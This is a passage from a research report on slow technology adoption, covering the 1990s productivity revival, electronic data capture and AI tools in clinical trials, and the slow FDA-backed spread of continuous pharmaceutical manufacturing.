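Official figures also measured services poorly. They implied that banks in the late 1990s were only about 80% as productive as in 1977, and lawyers only 65%. In 1977 customers banked at a teller's window, but twenty years later they could use 139,000 cash machines at any hour. The consumer price index also missed much of the fall in the price of video recorders, because it did not include them until 1987, about a decade after they began selling in volume.

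Official figures missed some improvements in quality, which probably made productivity growth look slower than it was. But a constant error would not change the trend. To explain the slow years and the faster growth after 1995, the errors would have had to grow and then shrink. There is little reason to think they shrank, because the internet was adding the kinds of convenience and variety that the figures missed. Statisticians corrected one large omission when they began to count software as an investment, but this added only 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points a year to GDP growth in the 1990s.

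A simpler explanation of Solow's remark is that there were still too few computers to add much to growth. In standard growth accounting, an input's contribution to growth equals its share of national income multiplied by its growth rate. If computers account for 1% of national income and their quantity grows by 30% a year, they add only 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. That matches the estimates for the 1970s and 1980s in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's review. By the late 1990s, the contribution had reached 1.0 to 1.1 points.

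The increase of 0.7 to 0.8 points equals between half and four-fifths of the acceleration in labour productivity, depending on whether growth reached 2.5% or 3%. The comparison is rough because the contributions refer to total output, not output per hour. Still, this explanation accounts for the slow years and much of the revival without assuming any hidden investment. It cannot explain why the same firm's returns grew over several years, because the method assumes that computers earn a normal return. The two accounts are compatible. The small number of computers probably explains most of what Solow saw in 1987, and slow reorganisation explains why buying more of them was not enough.

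### How long industries waited

In a July 2026 research note, Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng compared industries' investment in information and communications technology (ICT) with their later productivity growth. ICT investment reduced productivity growth slightly for the first four years. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked in year twelve at about 0.6 percentage points, as Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (2026). According to Zhao Ying's report for Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, the 0.6 points are the effect of each one-point rise in ICT investment as a share of the capital stock, so they are not an estimate of what computers did for the whole economy.

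Peng's four-year drag seems to conflict with the normal one-year returns that Brynjolfsson and Hitt found. But Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied only large firms, and a firm can gain by taking customers from a rival without making its industry more productive. Industry averages also include firms that used computers badly.

Peng gives three reasons for the delay. Chips and telecommunications equipment stayed expensive until competition increased in the 1990s. The internet and mobile phones were of limited use until enough people had them. Firms also had to spend at least $1.70 on software, data and reorganisation for every dollar of hardware, with about two-thirds of that going on software and databases. Brynjolfsson and Yang estimated about ten dollars of intangible assets for each dollar of computers. In a survey of projects to install company-wide planning software, hardware made up less than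 4% of an average start-up cost of $20.5 million. The size of the hidden investment, on which the J-curve depends, is therefore very uncertain.

The first two reasons were specific to the period. For an industry that increased its investment in 1984, the twelfth year was 1996, when equipment was getting cheaper and the internet was spreading. Part of the twelve-year lag may be due to that timing. If so, an industry that invested in 1995 would have had a shorter wait.

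The third reason is more likely to apply to other technologies. According to Lichtenberg, the industries that gained most were those that invested most in redesigning work, not the earliest adopters or the biggest spenders on hardware. Spending on reorganisation did not rise sharply until the mid-1990s, more than a decade after the first personal computers and at about the same time as productivity rose. There was therefore almost no lag between that spending and the productivity gains. This is hard to reconcile with the J-curve, under which a burst of unmeasured spending should lower measured productivity at first. Cheaper equipment and the spread of the internet may have raised productivity enough to hide the dip.

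### Recognising the revival at the time

Even after productivity had accelerated, economists needed several years of data to be confident of it. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) reconstructs what they could have known at the time. It uses a statistical model in which productivity growth switches between long high and low periods, and estimates the probability that the economy is in a high-growth period.

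With data up to 2025, the model clearly identifies a high-growth period from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s. With data only up to the end of 1997, the probability of high growth was rising, but the result was still uncertain. Labour productivity gave a more optimistic signal than total factor productivity, and began to pull ahead of it in about mid-1996. Heavy investment in computers can open such a gap because extra equipment directly raises output per hour.

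The reconstruction uses figures that statisticians have since revised, so economists in 1997 had even less evidence. They could not yet tell from the official data that a lasting acceleration had begun, although the personal computer had gone on sale sixteen years earlier and the revival was two years old.

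## Electronic tools in clinical trials

Drug companies test a new medicine at many hospitals and clinics at once. *The Use of Electronic Data Capture Tools in Clinical Trials* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2009) found that company-run trials with Canadian sites in 2006 and 2007 had a median of 39 sites each. The sites had to send their results to the sponsor, the company that runs and pays for a drug's development, and for decades they did so on paper. Software that replaced the paper took about 22 years to reach two-thirds of the industry, even though it looked like an easy gain. Researchers have also asked drug companies how long they take to adopt such tools, which nobody did for electric motors.

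### From paper forms to web forms

*Electronic data capture* (Babre, 2011) describes how trials collected data on paper. Hospital staff copied each patient's results from the hospital file onto a case report form. A monitor travelled to the hospital, checked the form against the file and sent it to a data team, who typed it into a database twice to catch errors. If an entry looked wrong, the monitor took the question back to the hospital. Monitors worked for the sponsor or for a contract research organisation (CRO), a firm that runs trials for sponsors.

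With electronic data capture (EDC), hospital staff type the results into a web form that feeds the sponsor's central database. The software can flag an impossible value immediately, and nobody has to ship or retype anything. According to PharmaVoice's *The Paper Chase*, an article from the early days of web forms, Novartis needed less than five days to lock a trial's database (declare the data final and ready for analysis), compared with 16 weeks on paper. Merck reported a 22% saving on data management.

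Those were success stories from two large companies, but even half the gain would have been attractive. In Mansfield's model of imitation, a tool that pays for itself so quickly should spread fast, but EDC did not. CenterWatch's *MAGI East 2023* (2023) gives the 22-year figure, from a talk by Ken Getz, who directs the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development (Tufts CSDD) in Boston. He counts from the early 1990s until two-thirds of companies had adopted EDC. Electronic patient-reported outcomes, which let patients record their symptoms on a device instead of in a paper diary, came out in the mid-1990s and still had not reached two-thirds adoption by 2023.

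The 22 years include most of a decade when few hospitals had a usable internet connection. Counting from 2000 gives roughly 12 to 15 years, which is still slow for software.

Adoption estimates also depend on whether a survey counts companies or trials, because a company can count as a user while most of its trials remain on paper. El Emam and colleagues counted trials, and asked site coordinators which features their systems had instead of relying on the label "EDC". They estimated that 41% of trials in Canada used EDC in 2006–07, whereas earlier surveys, many of which counted companies, had suggested 20%. Many hospitals also kept paper originals because they were unsure whether regulators would accept electronic ones. Their staff therefore wrote everything down and then typed it into the new system, which cancelled part of the benefit.

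By 2017 all 250 data managers in a Tufts CSDD survey used electronic data capture (EDC), according to Fierce Biotech's *Electronic data capture systems not speeding clinical trials as expected*. Yet sponsors took an average of 36.1 days to lock a database after the last patient's last visit, up from 33.4 days in 2007. Tufts CSDD's *Tufts Impact Report 2017 eClinical Landscape Study* (2018) attributes the increase largely to the growing volume and variety of data. Sponsors seem to have used EDC to collect more data, so the lock time understates its benefit to them.

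Poor preparation also slowed trials down. In the 2017 survey, 83% of respondents had at some time released a trial's database only after the first patient had come in. Teams that did this took ten days to enter a patient's data, compared with five for the others, and about 75% longer to lock the database. Badly run trials may be late at everything, so the late release may not have caused all of the difference. But the software could not save much time if it wasn't ready when the trial started. EDC also didn't change the sponsor's business model, since the same company still ran the same kind of trial and sold the same kind of drug.

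### How long one company takes

Tufts CSDD then studied how individual companies adopt tools for running trials. Its researchers interviewed people at drug companies, used their answers to divide adoption into four stages, and surveyed staff around the world about how long each stage took.

Applied Clinical Trials' *Accelerating Innovation Adoption to Support Drug Development Operations* (2022) reports 20 interviews and 552 survey responses, while Tufts CSDD's summary of its later white paper reports 26 interviews and 631 responses. Both give the same breakdown by company size, so they almost certainly describe one survey, with more responses in the later count. The average hardly changed, from "about 6 years" to 5.8.

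*Change Management Confounds Clinical Trial Professionals*, from the Association of Clinical Research Professionals (ACRP), gives the length of each stage. *Optimizing the Process for Adopting DCT Solutions* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2023) identifies the stage respondents found hardest.

| Stage | What the company does | Average length | Respondents who found it hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Identifies a need and plans how to assess a tool | 14 months | about 10% |
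| Evaluation | Chooses suppliers and runs pilots | 16 months | about 10% |
| Decision | Reviews the pilots and builds agreement | 16 months | about 33% |
| Full implementation | Trains staff and extends the tool to all its trials | 23 months | 47% |

The company takes 69 months in total to adopt an electronic tool. It spends two-thirds of that time planning, testing and deciding, and less than two years on the roll-out. American railroads needed nine years to go from 10% to 90% diesel locomotives, but they had to buy the locomotives, whereas a drug company can license software for every trial at once.

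Individual answers ranged from 1.5 to 10 years. Mid-size companies were slowest at 6.6 years, and the published differences imply about 5.6 years for large companies and 4.9 for small ones. CROs took only 3.1 years. They sell trial services, so a better tool can win them customers, whereas sponsors earn their money from the drug. Small companies have fewer departments to persuade and fewer trials to convert, so their speed may be a poor guide to how a large company could manage the same change.

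The six-year average also helps to explain why EDC took 22 years to reach two-thirds of the industry. If a typical company needs six years, the company that brought adoption to two-thirds began in about year 16. It began even later under the looser definition in the 2022 article, which counts companies that have only decided to adopt. Most of the industry's delay therefore came from companies starting late, as with electric motors.

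Respondents gave these durations from memory, and the question's framing probably made them longer. It asked about innovations that had not yet reached industry-wide adoption, such as electronic consent forms, which excluded any tool that had already spread quickly. It also meant that many respondents were probably describing a process their company had not finished, so they had to guess at the last stage. The 631 responses came from about 225 companies, so some people were describing the same events. In the earlier count, 30% of respondents had little or no influence on adoption decisions.

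Frustration may also have biased the answers. Nearly 80% of respondents said adoption took longer than expected, and 61% thought their company was slower than its peers. Six years therefore reflects how long adoption feels to people inside drug companies, but it may be too high as an average for all new tools. Bias is less likely to explain the gap between CROs and sponsors, since both groups answered the same questions, though CROs made up only about a tenth of the sample.

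### What respondents blamed

Regulation came up at every stage, mostly because the rules were unclear. Companies wanted their lawyers to approve a tool before each further step, and lawyers have little reason to approve one when they are unsure what a regulator will accept. But respondents also listed new regulatory guidance among the main reasons for looking at an innovation, so regulators can speed adoption by stating what they will allow.

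Incentives inside companies were a separate obstacle. Trial managers are responsible for meeting deadlines and budgets, and 42% of respondents said that pursuing an innovation posed a moderate or high risk to their performance review. Their incentives were much like those of the football cutters in Sialkot.

The same problem arises between organisations. Christine Senn of Centricity Research, which runs trial sites, told ACRP that her company was early to adopt electronic source records, which let monitors review data without travelling. No sponsor or CRO would contribute to the cost, although the system cost far less than flying a monitor in. The sites paid for it, and much of the saving went to the sponsors and CROs.

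Respondents also blamed staff turnover, weak support from senior managers and departments that wanted different things. In his 2023 talk, Getz said that companies often tried several suppliers at once on unusual projects and measured success in ways that mattered to only one department. After 16 months of such pilots, a company may have little evidence to base a decision on, which would help explain why the next stage takes another 16 months.

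Companies with a dedicated innovation group were not clearly faster than those without one. *If You Build It ... Will They Come?* (Getz, 2026) attributes this to central teams designing a tool for an idealised trial and the people who run real trials going back to what they know. Companies whose senior managers took part at every stage reported shorter times. Managers' support may help, or managers may prefer to be seen with projects that are going well. The survey does not show how many months each obstacle added.

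### Remote trials during the pandemic and after

Covid-19 tested these explanations. In a decentralised trial, patients take part wholly or partly from home, through video appointments, electronic consent forms, wearable sensors and drugs sent by post. When the pandemic kept patients away from hospitals in 2020, sponsors adopted these methods within months. They shortened the planning stage and skipped evaluation.

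By 2023, according to Applied Clinical Trials, sponsors' use of remote methods had fallen well below its level in the first year of the pandemic, and suppliers were laying off staff. The data company IQVIA found such methods in only 1% of new industry trials listed on the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. That figure is probably too low, because a sponsor can use an electronic consent form without mentioning it in a registry entry. But sponsors also reported a decline to Tufts CSDD.

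The surge shows that companies can adopt such tools in much less than 69 months. It doesn't show whether regulation or habit had slowed them more, because both obstacles weakened at the same time. Regulators were unusually accommodating, and nobody could insist on the old way of working when patients could not come in. The retreat is more informative because companies used remote methods less in 2023 even though regulators were issuing guidance on them, which made unclear rules less of an excuse. Regulation therefore seems to have been a smaller part of the problem than respondents suggested.

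Habit may not explain all of the rest, because a remote trial is plainly better than a suspended one but not necessarily better than an ordinary one. The evidence on this is thin. Tufts CSDD's *Evidence in the Literature on Investigative Site Usage and Experience* (2025) reviewed 16,790 articles published since 2022 on trials with remote components and found that only 6% contained survey or performance data. Trials that used every type of remote tool often kept 75–90% of their participants, but many turned away more than 60% of the volunteers they screened.

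The review includes one direct comparison, by Sommer and colleagues in 2018. In the remote group, 11% of patients dropped out, compared with 40% in the conventional group. But the remote group enrolled a smaller share of candidates and followed instructions less well, and 56% of its patients needed extra technical support. The trial had only 23 patients in total, so none of these differences is reliable. In another trial, staff spent about 30 hours on each participant. A sponsor that saw results like these could reasonably have gone back to hospital visits, and it might have learned this earlier from the evaluation it skipped in 2020.

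### AI in trial operations

Sponsors and CROs are now going through the same process with AI, which they use to choose trial sites, find patients, check data and draft documents for regulators. Between May and August 2024, Tufts CSDD surveyed 302 people at 79 companies about the use of AI in 36 such activities. *The Adoption and Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* reports that, on average, 10.7% had fully implemented AI, meaning they used it in most trials through a repeatable process. Another 22.1% had moved beyond pilots, 30.3% were starting or piloting, and 36.9% were not using it.

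Five years earlier, a Tufts CSDD survey had put AI use in clinical operations at 61%, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Tufts CSDD adoption AI high across industry*. AI use surely did not fall between 2019 and 2024, so the earlier survey must have counted much lighter use. This is a good reason to distrust any adoption figure given without a definition.

The 2024 respondents also described 36 uses of AI, which saved an average of 18% of the time after counting the time people spent checking the output. *New Insights On the Impact of AI-Enabled Solutions* (Getz, 2025) reports savings of 75% for monitoring patients, 63% for assembling regulatory documents and about 10% for writing study reports. These savings are on single tasks, and a company that halves a two-month task finishes its trial a month earlier only if the trial was waiting for that task. Companies spent an average of $1.1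 million on each use, and two-thirds had little confidence in the data behind the tools.

A newer analysis estimates the effect of an AI monitoring agent on a whole development programme. The agent reviews incoming data and drafts emails to trial sites, and a human monitor checks most of its work. Medable, which sells trial software, supplied time savings and costs for its agent, and Tufts CSDD combined them with its own data on cancer trials. Medable's *New Tufts CSDD analysis finds AI agents can deliver* (2026) estimates savings of about 18 weeks, and of $5.6 million in site-visit costs for a Phase 3 trial, the large confirmatory test before approval. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) gives about 10 weeks, but the components Medable reports, 109 to 119 days from faster enrolment and two weeks from an earlier database lock, add up to about 18.

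Enrolment therefore accounts for almost nine-tenths of the time saved. Axios points out that finding suitable patients and getting their consent are only partly information problems, so this is surprising for software that mainly checks data. The two weeks saved by faster closing follow much more directly from what the agent does, and would be a large improvement on the 36 days sponsors needed in 2017.

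IQVIA (2026) finds that investment in AI and other innovations is not yet making drug development faster overall. Most companies have not had the tools for long, and few have changed how they work. Medidata's June survey, *How is AI Being Used in Clinical Trials?* (2026), found that 82% of organisations had used AI in trial operations for 18 months or less. Bain's *Clinical trials face persistent challenges and new opportunities* reports that 65% of sponsors and CROs are piloting AI tools, while 16% are redesigning jobs and workflows around them.

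On the Tufts timetable, a company first uses a tool when evaluation begins, in about month 14. A sponsor that had used a tool for 18 months by June 2026 would have been in month 32, still deciding whether to adopt it, and would finish rolling it out in about mid-2029. A CRO that spent the same share of its time in each stage would finish in about mid-2027. Medable officials told Axios in August 2026 that AI agents could become standard in some trials in three to five years, or between 2029 and 2031. That is no earlier than the sponsor's roll-out would finish on the Tufts timetable.

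## Continuous manufacturing of medicines

Drug companies make most medicines in batches, stopping after each step to test the material before moving it to the next. In continuous manufacturing, the material flows through the steps without a pause. Oil refineries and food factories have long worked this way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been encouraging drug companies to modernise their plants since 2002. It approved the first medicine made on a continuous line in 2015 and had approved 17 by May 2026. Continuous manufacturing has spread even more slowly than clinical-trial software, although it had already succeeded in other industries and the main regulator wanted companies to use it.

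### How a tablet line works

In a batch plant, workers load the powder for a whole lot into a blender. They run it for a fixed time, such as ten minutes, then empty it and send samples to a laboratory. Many recipes also need granulation, which binds the powder into larger grains, followed by drying and milling. A press then forms the tablets and another machine coats them. The lot may have to wait in containers after each step. These waits can add weeks or months, partly because some companies ship half-finished material to plants in other countries, according to Lee's FDA blog post *Modernizing the Way Drugs Are Made*.

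*Continuous Manufacturing of Small Molecule Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (Wahlich, 2021) describes the simplest continuous line, which leaves out granulation. Each ingredient sits in a hopper on a weighing platform, and a turning screw pushes the powder out. A controller tracks how fast the hopper is losing weight and adjusts the screw to keep the flow steady. The powders run into a blender that mixes them as they pass through, a second blender adds a lubricant, and the mixture drops into a rotary press. The flow is least certain while a hopper is being refilled, because its weight no longer shows how much powder is leaving. Wahlich advises refilling within ten seconds, before the hopper is less than a fifth full.

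Mills, tablet presses and packaging lines already ran continuously, according to PharmTech, whereas blending, drying and coating were traditionally done one batch at a time. To build a continuous line, engineers had to redesign the blenders and dryers and then link all the machines. Most continuous lines still coat their tablets in batches.

Linking the machines made faults harder to isolate. A faulty batch stays in its container, but on a continuous line bad powder mixes with good powder as it moves. Engineers put a tracer into the line and time how long it takes to come out to find the residence time distribution, the spread of times that particles spend inside. If a feeder drops a lump of active ingredient at noon, and nearly all the material that entered with it leaves the press two to eight minutes later, the company can discard the tablets made between 12:02 and 12:08 and keep the rest.

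The line needs sensors to catch the lump in time. Process analytical technology (PAT) is the FDA's term for measuring materials during production and using the results to control the process. For example, a sensor can shine near-infrared light on the blended powder to estimate how much drug it contains. With enough of these measurements, a company can release tablets without laboratory tests on the finished product.

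A company that wants more tablets from a batch process usually needs a bigger blender, and must show that it mixes as well as the small one. On a continuous line, the company can run the same equipment longer or faster. Horowitz (2010), in *Is The Reign Of Batch Processing Coming To An End?*, gives the example of equipment that handles 10 to 40 kg an hour, which produces 80 to 320 kg in an eight-hour shift.

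### Why other industries switched first

According to *Using Residence Time Distributions (RTDs) to Address the Traceability of Raw Materials*, manufacturers began moving from batches to continuous flow during the Industrial Revolution and now make most commodity chemicals, petrochemicals and food this way. A refinery makes a few products in huge volumes, so it can run for very long periods and spread the cost of a specialised plant over that output. A medicine for a small group of patients may need only a short run, and batch equipment can easily switch to another product afterwards.

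Continuous equipment was also once available only for volumes larger than many drug companies wanted, and smaller machines arrived over the following two decades, according to *Removing Regulatory Hurdles for Continuous Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Fisher, O'Connor and colleagues, 2023). Engineers can calculate how the liquids and gases in a refinery will flow, but tablets start as powders, which are much harder to predict because the active ingredient can gather in one place.

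Makers of bulk chemicals and food also tend to have thin margins, so they gain a lot from a slightly cheaper process. John Kossik, an engineer who had advocated continuous drug manufacturing for years, told Horowitz that drug companies would all have switched to it if patents had not given them such high margins.

### From the 2002 initiative to 17 approvals

In August 2002 the FDA began to modernise how it enforces good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally binding quality rules for making medicines, which it had last updated in 1978. FDA's *Pharmaceutical cGMPs for the 21st Century* (2004), the final report on the initiative, acknowledged that companies were reluctant to change their processes because of "perceived, and sometimes real, regulatory hurdles". FDA's *PAT* (2004), guidance on process analytical technology issued that September, encouraged companies to measure quality during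 production and listed continuous processing among the likely benefits, but left the decision to them.

Companies still had no complete continuous production line to copy. In 2007 the drug company Novartis and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up a ten-year research centre, with a budget of $65 million according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Ditch batch* (2008). In 2011 MIT researchers ran a laboratory-scale process that was the first automated one to go from raw ingredients to finished medicine, according to *Why We Need Continuous Pharmaceutical Manufacturing and How to Make it Happen*, by Badman, Cooney and colleagues.

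In 2014 the FDA created the Emerging Technology Program, in which its reviewers and inspectors meet companies to resolve problems with a new technology before the companies apply for approval. The first approval came in July 2015, for Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis drug. Its maker, Vertex, developed the production line itself and installed it in a 4,000-square-foot plant in Boston, according to a 2016 article by Warmington. In April 2016 the FDA allowed Janssen, a division of Johnson & Johnson, to switch its HIV drug Prezista from batch to continuous production, the first such switch. Wahlich reports that a batch of Prezista had taken two weeks and seven rooms, while the new line needed one day and two rooms.

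Other companies followed slowly. The FDA had approved ten continuous manufacturing applications by July 2021, according to *FDA officials tout progress and achievements*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Fisher and colleagues' figures imply 14 by mid-2023, and *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports 17 by May 2026. That is about 1.7 approvals a year up to July 2021 and 1.4 a year since.

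More than 24,000 prescription drug products have FDA approval (FDA, 2026), so 17 is about one in 1,400. The comparison is somewhat unfair because many of those products are older than the technology. But Fisher and colleagues found that even among applications to the FDA, fewer than 1% used advanced manufacturing of any kind.

The count of 17 may also include some drugs more than once, because *The State of the State* (Van Arnum, 2026) describes the 17 as approved submissions. It may miss some newer products too. In 2021 the FDA decided that continuous direct compression, the simple process without granulation, no longer needed special handling by its Emerging Technology Program, and passed later applications to its ordinary reviewers. If the published total covers only that program, the apparent slowdown since 2021 could partly reflect this change.

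Interest in the technology is much wider than its use. By December 2025 the programme had accepted 72 continuous manufacturing projects, compared with nine for modelling and AI. But companies can join before they have chosen a drug, so many of these projects may never lead to an application.

### Whether continuous production speeds up approval

Many companies feared that an unfamiliar process would delay approval, which would postpone sales while the patent was running out. The FDA therefore compared six approved applications for continuously made tablets and other solid oral drugs with 134 similar ones for drugs made in batches. It reported in 2022 that it had approved the continuous ones nine months sooner on average. The continuously made drugs also reached the market twelve months sooner after submission, an advantage the agency valued at $171 million to $537 million.

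The estimates of value range from $171 million to $537 million mostly because the lower one uses the median and the higher one uses the mean. By the median, continuous products were only three months faster to approval and four months faster to market. By the mean, they were twelve months faster to market. Both estimates work out to about $43–45 million a month. The lower estimate is a better guide to a typical product, because a few batch applications with long delays can raise the mean a great deal but barely affect the median.

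Even the four months may have little to do with manufacturing. Four of the six continuous products had breakthrough designation, which the FDA gives to promising drugs for serious conditions to speed up their review. A company with such a drug also has more reason to choose continuous production, because it lets the company supply the market without first scaling up to bigger equipment. The companies behind all six products had also discussed their plans with the Emerging Technology Program. With only six products, nobody can separate these influences.

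The time between approval and launch is more informative, because a faster review cannot shorten it directly. Continuous products launched three months sooner after approval on average, which fits the claim that companies can increase output by running the line for longer. But the difference may also arise because companies prepare harder for the launch of a breakthrough drug.

The audit found little sign that continuous manufacturing caused extra trouble after approval. There were no mentions of a manufacturing process change in annual reports for the five products made only by continuous methods, compared with 33 in those for 114 batch products. At the batch rate, five products would have had only one or two mentions in total, so finding none is unremarkable. Inspectors did find more process-related problems at continuous plants, which the FDA attributes partly to its own unfamiliarity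 with such plants.

The audit is good evidence that continuous production need not delay approval, at least for companies that consult the FDA early, but weak evidence that switching would bring a drug to market sooner.

### Why companies kept their batch plants

Most drug companies already owned batch plants and had written off their cost, so, like the owners of steam-powered mills before them, they had little reason to replace them. In *Modernizing Pharmaceutical Manufacturing*, Lee, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) therefore expected continuous lines mainly for new drugs, or for existing drugs with very large markets that needed more capacity anyway.

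New drugs posed a different problem, because companies choose a manufacturing process early in development, when speed is the priority and most candidates will still fail. A chemist trained in batch methods can make the first supplies quickly. Developing a continuous process at the same time would cost extra, and a small company with one or two candidates may not have the money. Once the drug looks likely to succeed, the company can afford the work, but changing the process might then delay approval. Matt Hanson of the chemicals supplier MilliporeSigma described this problem to Warmington.

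After approval, switching becomes harder still. The company must validate the new process by proving that it reliably makes the same product, then get permission from regulators in each country where it sells the drug. Brookings' *Promoting Continuous Manufacturing in the Pharmaceutical Sector*, which summarises an October 2015 meeting held with the FDA, reports that participants praised the agency but worried about regulators abroad. If one country refuses, the company may have to run both a batch plant and a continuous line for the same drug.

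The savings from continuous manufacturing are small compared with what a successful drug earns. Fisher and colleagues cite an unnamed company that reported halving its operating costs after switching, with 33% less waste and 80% less time spent on manufacturing and testing. Wahlich gives the same 33% and 80% as part of Janssen's plans in 2017, so some of these figures may be targets rather than results. The audit's valuation implies a drug with sales of about $530 million a year. If making it costs 10% of sales, halving that cost would save about $26 million a year. A four-month delay to the launch would lose about $177 million in sales, or more than six years of savings. Even a modest risk of delay could therefore make batch production the sensible choice.

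Makers of generic drugs have much lower margins, so cheaper production should matter more to them. Fisher and colleagues cite an analysis which found that a continuous tablet plant in the United States could be a better investment than a batch plant in China or India, for both generic and brand-name companies. Yet by mid-2023 the FDA had not approved any continuously made generics. The analysis may have underestimated the cost of switching, or generic companies may have been unable to raise the money, since their thin profits leave little to spend on a new plant and specialist staff. They also make many different products, and participants at the Brookings meeting warned that patents could be an obstacle if a line could not handle alternative recipes.

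Skilled people are scarce too. A continuous line needs experts in statistics, sensors and process control, while drug companies have mostly hired chemists who know batch production. Hovione, a Portuguese contract manufacturer, recruited mathematicians and data scientists, including some who had worked with petrochemical companies. Wahlich reports that participants at a symposium in February 2021 chose the availability of skills as what would most speed up adoption. Asked whether regulatory approval was a barrier, 47% said yes and 53% said no.

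Elsewhere, companies have been more critical of regulation. The US Government Accountability Office's *Drug Manufacturing* (2023) found that few drugs used advanced manufacturing and that the FDA did not know whether all its efforts to encourage it were working. According to the broadcaster WOKV, 15 industry stakeholders told the office that uncertainty about approval weakened the business case for advanced manufacturing. The FDA replied that companies' decisions depended mostly on factors outside the agency's control, according to RAPS's *Advanced manufacturing*.

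The timing of approvals mostly supports the FDA. Companies had said they were waiting for early meetings with the agency, a first approval, a first switch from batch production and written guidance. The FDA had provided all of these by 2019, when it published draft guidance, and international guidance followed in 2023. If uncertainty about the FDA had been the main obstacle, approvals should have accelerated, but so far they have not. Some of the effect may come later, since a company that chose continuous production for an early-stage drug in 2019 might not yet have finished testing it. Companies also still have reason to hesitate because of regulators in other countries.

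Badman and colleagues, several of whom worked on continuous manufacturing in industry or at universities, concluded that encouragement was not enough. They called the progress of the previous 12 years "hardly admirable" and proposed tax breaks, faster reviews and possibly a period of market exclusivity for continuously made drugs. Exclusivity would make up for the small savings from continuous manufacturing, because a few extra months of sales can be worth more than years of cheaper production.

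### How past forecasts turned out

People who knew the industry well repeatedly expected faster change. In an October 2004 paper, Matthew Mollan and Mayur Lodaya of Pfizer predicted that drug manufacturing would change radically within five to ten years (Pharma Manufacturing, *Continuous Processing in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing*, 2004). In 2010 Lodaya, by then at GlaxoSmithKline, told Horowitz that continuous processes would account for 20% of the industry's production in another ten years. Ralf Kretzschmar of Glatt Systemtechnik, an equipment maker, thought it could take only five.

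| Made in | Forecast | Due | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Radical change in drug manufacturing (Mollan and Lodaya) | 2009–14 | No FDA approvals before 2015 |
| 2010 | Up to 20% of production continuous (Kretzschmar) | 2015 | First FDA approval, in July 2015 |
| 2010 | 20% of production continuous (Lodaya) | 2020 | Ten FDA approvals by July 2021 |
| 2011 | Existing processes obsolete (Janet Woodcock, FDA) | 2036 | 17 FDA approvals by May 2026 |
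| 2016 | 70% of Johnson & Johnson's highest-volume products continuous | 2024 | Two of its products on Wahlich's 2021 list |

The 2010 forecasts were about the share of production, which approvals measure imperfectly because one popular drug can outweigh hundreds of others. But for 17 products out of 24,000 to make up 20% of production, each would have to sell about 350 times the volume of an average product. That is very unlikely, especially as several treat cystic fibrosis or particular cancers. The 2010 forecasters also put continuous production at up to 5% or a "single digit" percentage at the time, five years before the FDA's first approval. They must have used a looser definition, perhaps counting single continuous steps in otherwise ordinary plants.

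Johnson & Johnson's target is harder to check because the company did not say publicly how many products the target covered. Wahlich's list includes Prezista and the painkiller Tramacet, which had approval in Japan. The FDA had granted only 17 approvals across all companies by 2026, so Johnson & Johnson almost certainly missed its target unless it had very few products in mind. Its successful first switch was also a poor guide to how soon it could convert the rest of its range.

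The optimists were right about the benefits of continuous production and the FDA's support for it, but they seem to have mistaken companies' interest for a sign of imminent use. In 2010 one supplier said seven of the ten largest drug companies were doing some continuous processing, and Lodaya said every large and mid-size company had an active programme. Surveys that count companies could mislead about clinical-trial software in the same way.

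Some people in the industry were more cautious. Mark Griffiths, who ran the contract manufacturer Carbogen Amcis, told Warmington in 2016 that continuous processing would not reach 25% of the market in ten years. Lukas Utiger of Patheon, another contract manufacturer, stood by his estimate from the late 1990s of 1% to 5%. Both companies had worked with small continuous reactors for years and had seen which reactions worked well in them. Even so, five to ten years remained a popular horizon, and a National Academies committee used it again in 2021 when it selected the innovations most likely to advance drug manufacturing.

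In 2011 Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre, told a conference that the manufacturing processes of the time would be obsolete in 25 years, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Continuous manufacturing will make current methods "obsolete", FDA says*. Her forecast has ten years left. Total approvals for continuous manufacturing grew by about 12% a year between July 2021 and May 2026. If that were the early part of a logistic curve, the growth rate k would be about 0.11, and continuous manufacturing would take about 40 years to go from 10% to 90% of products. This estimate is rough because there are so few approvals, and a large new incentive could change the pace. But many of the drugs that will win approval in 2036 are already in early development, when companies usually settle on a batch process.

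## Changing an approved manufacturing process, and using AI in drug factories

Switching a licensed medicine to continuous production requires permission from many countries' regulators. Less drastic changes, such as moving to a new factory or replacing a laboratory test, often require it too. The industry calls all of these post-approval changes. According to *Approaches to Design an Efficient, Predictable Global Post-approval Change Management System* (Vinther, Ramnarine and colleagues, 2024), getting a change approved in every country usually takes three to five years. Buyers of electric motors and computers didn't have to wait for dozens of governments to agree, so post-approval changes show how much regulation itself can add to an adoption lag. AI could make the wait a bigger problem, because retraining an AI model may count as changing the manufacturing process.

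### One change, from decision to last approval

Suppose a company wants to move production of a vaccine to a new factory. The time the change takes is counted from when the company's quality department approves the plan, after checking that it meets GMP rules. Some countries let the company make the change and report it afterwards, but suppose 60 must approve it first. They ask for different documents, so the company prepares several versions of the application. Some regulators also accept an application only after a particular foreign regulator has approved the change, so the company cannot submit all the applications at once.

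Each regulator reviews the data, may send questions, and decides. Once enough countries have approved the change, the company starts to supply them from the new factory. For the other countries, it has to keep the old factory running or build up a stock beforehand. Angelika Joos of the drug company MSD told a conference in March 2025 that companies must estimate how long approvals will take before deciding how much to stockpile, and that a drug may run short if the stock runs out first (Eglovitch, 2025, *Industry officials*). The stock also has to stay within its shelf life, so stockpiling a vaccine that keeps for two years cannot cover a five-year wait. The change is complete when the last regulator approves it and the company can close the old factory.

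Changes also overlap, which multiplies the versions of a product that a company makes. One pending change means two versions, while six allow up to 2⁶ = 64, because each country could have approved any combination of them. One member of Vinther's team recalls a year in which a company made 83 batches of a vaccine in 55 versions.

### How long regulators take

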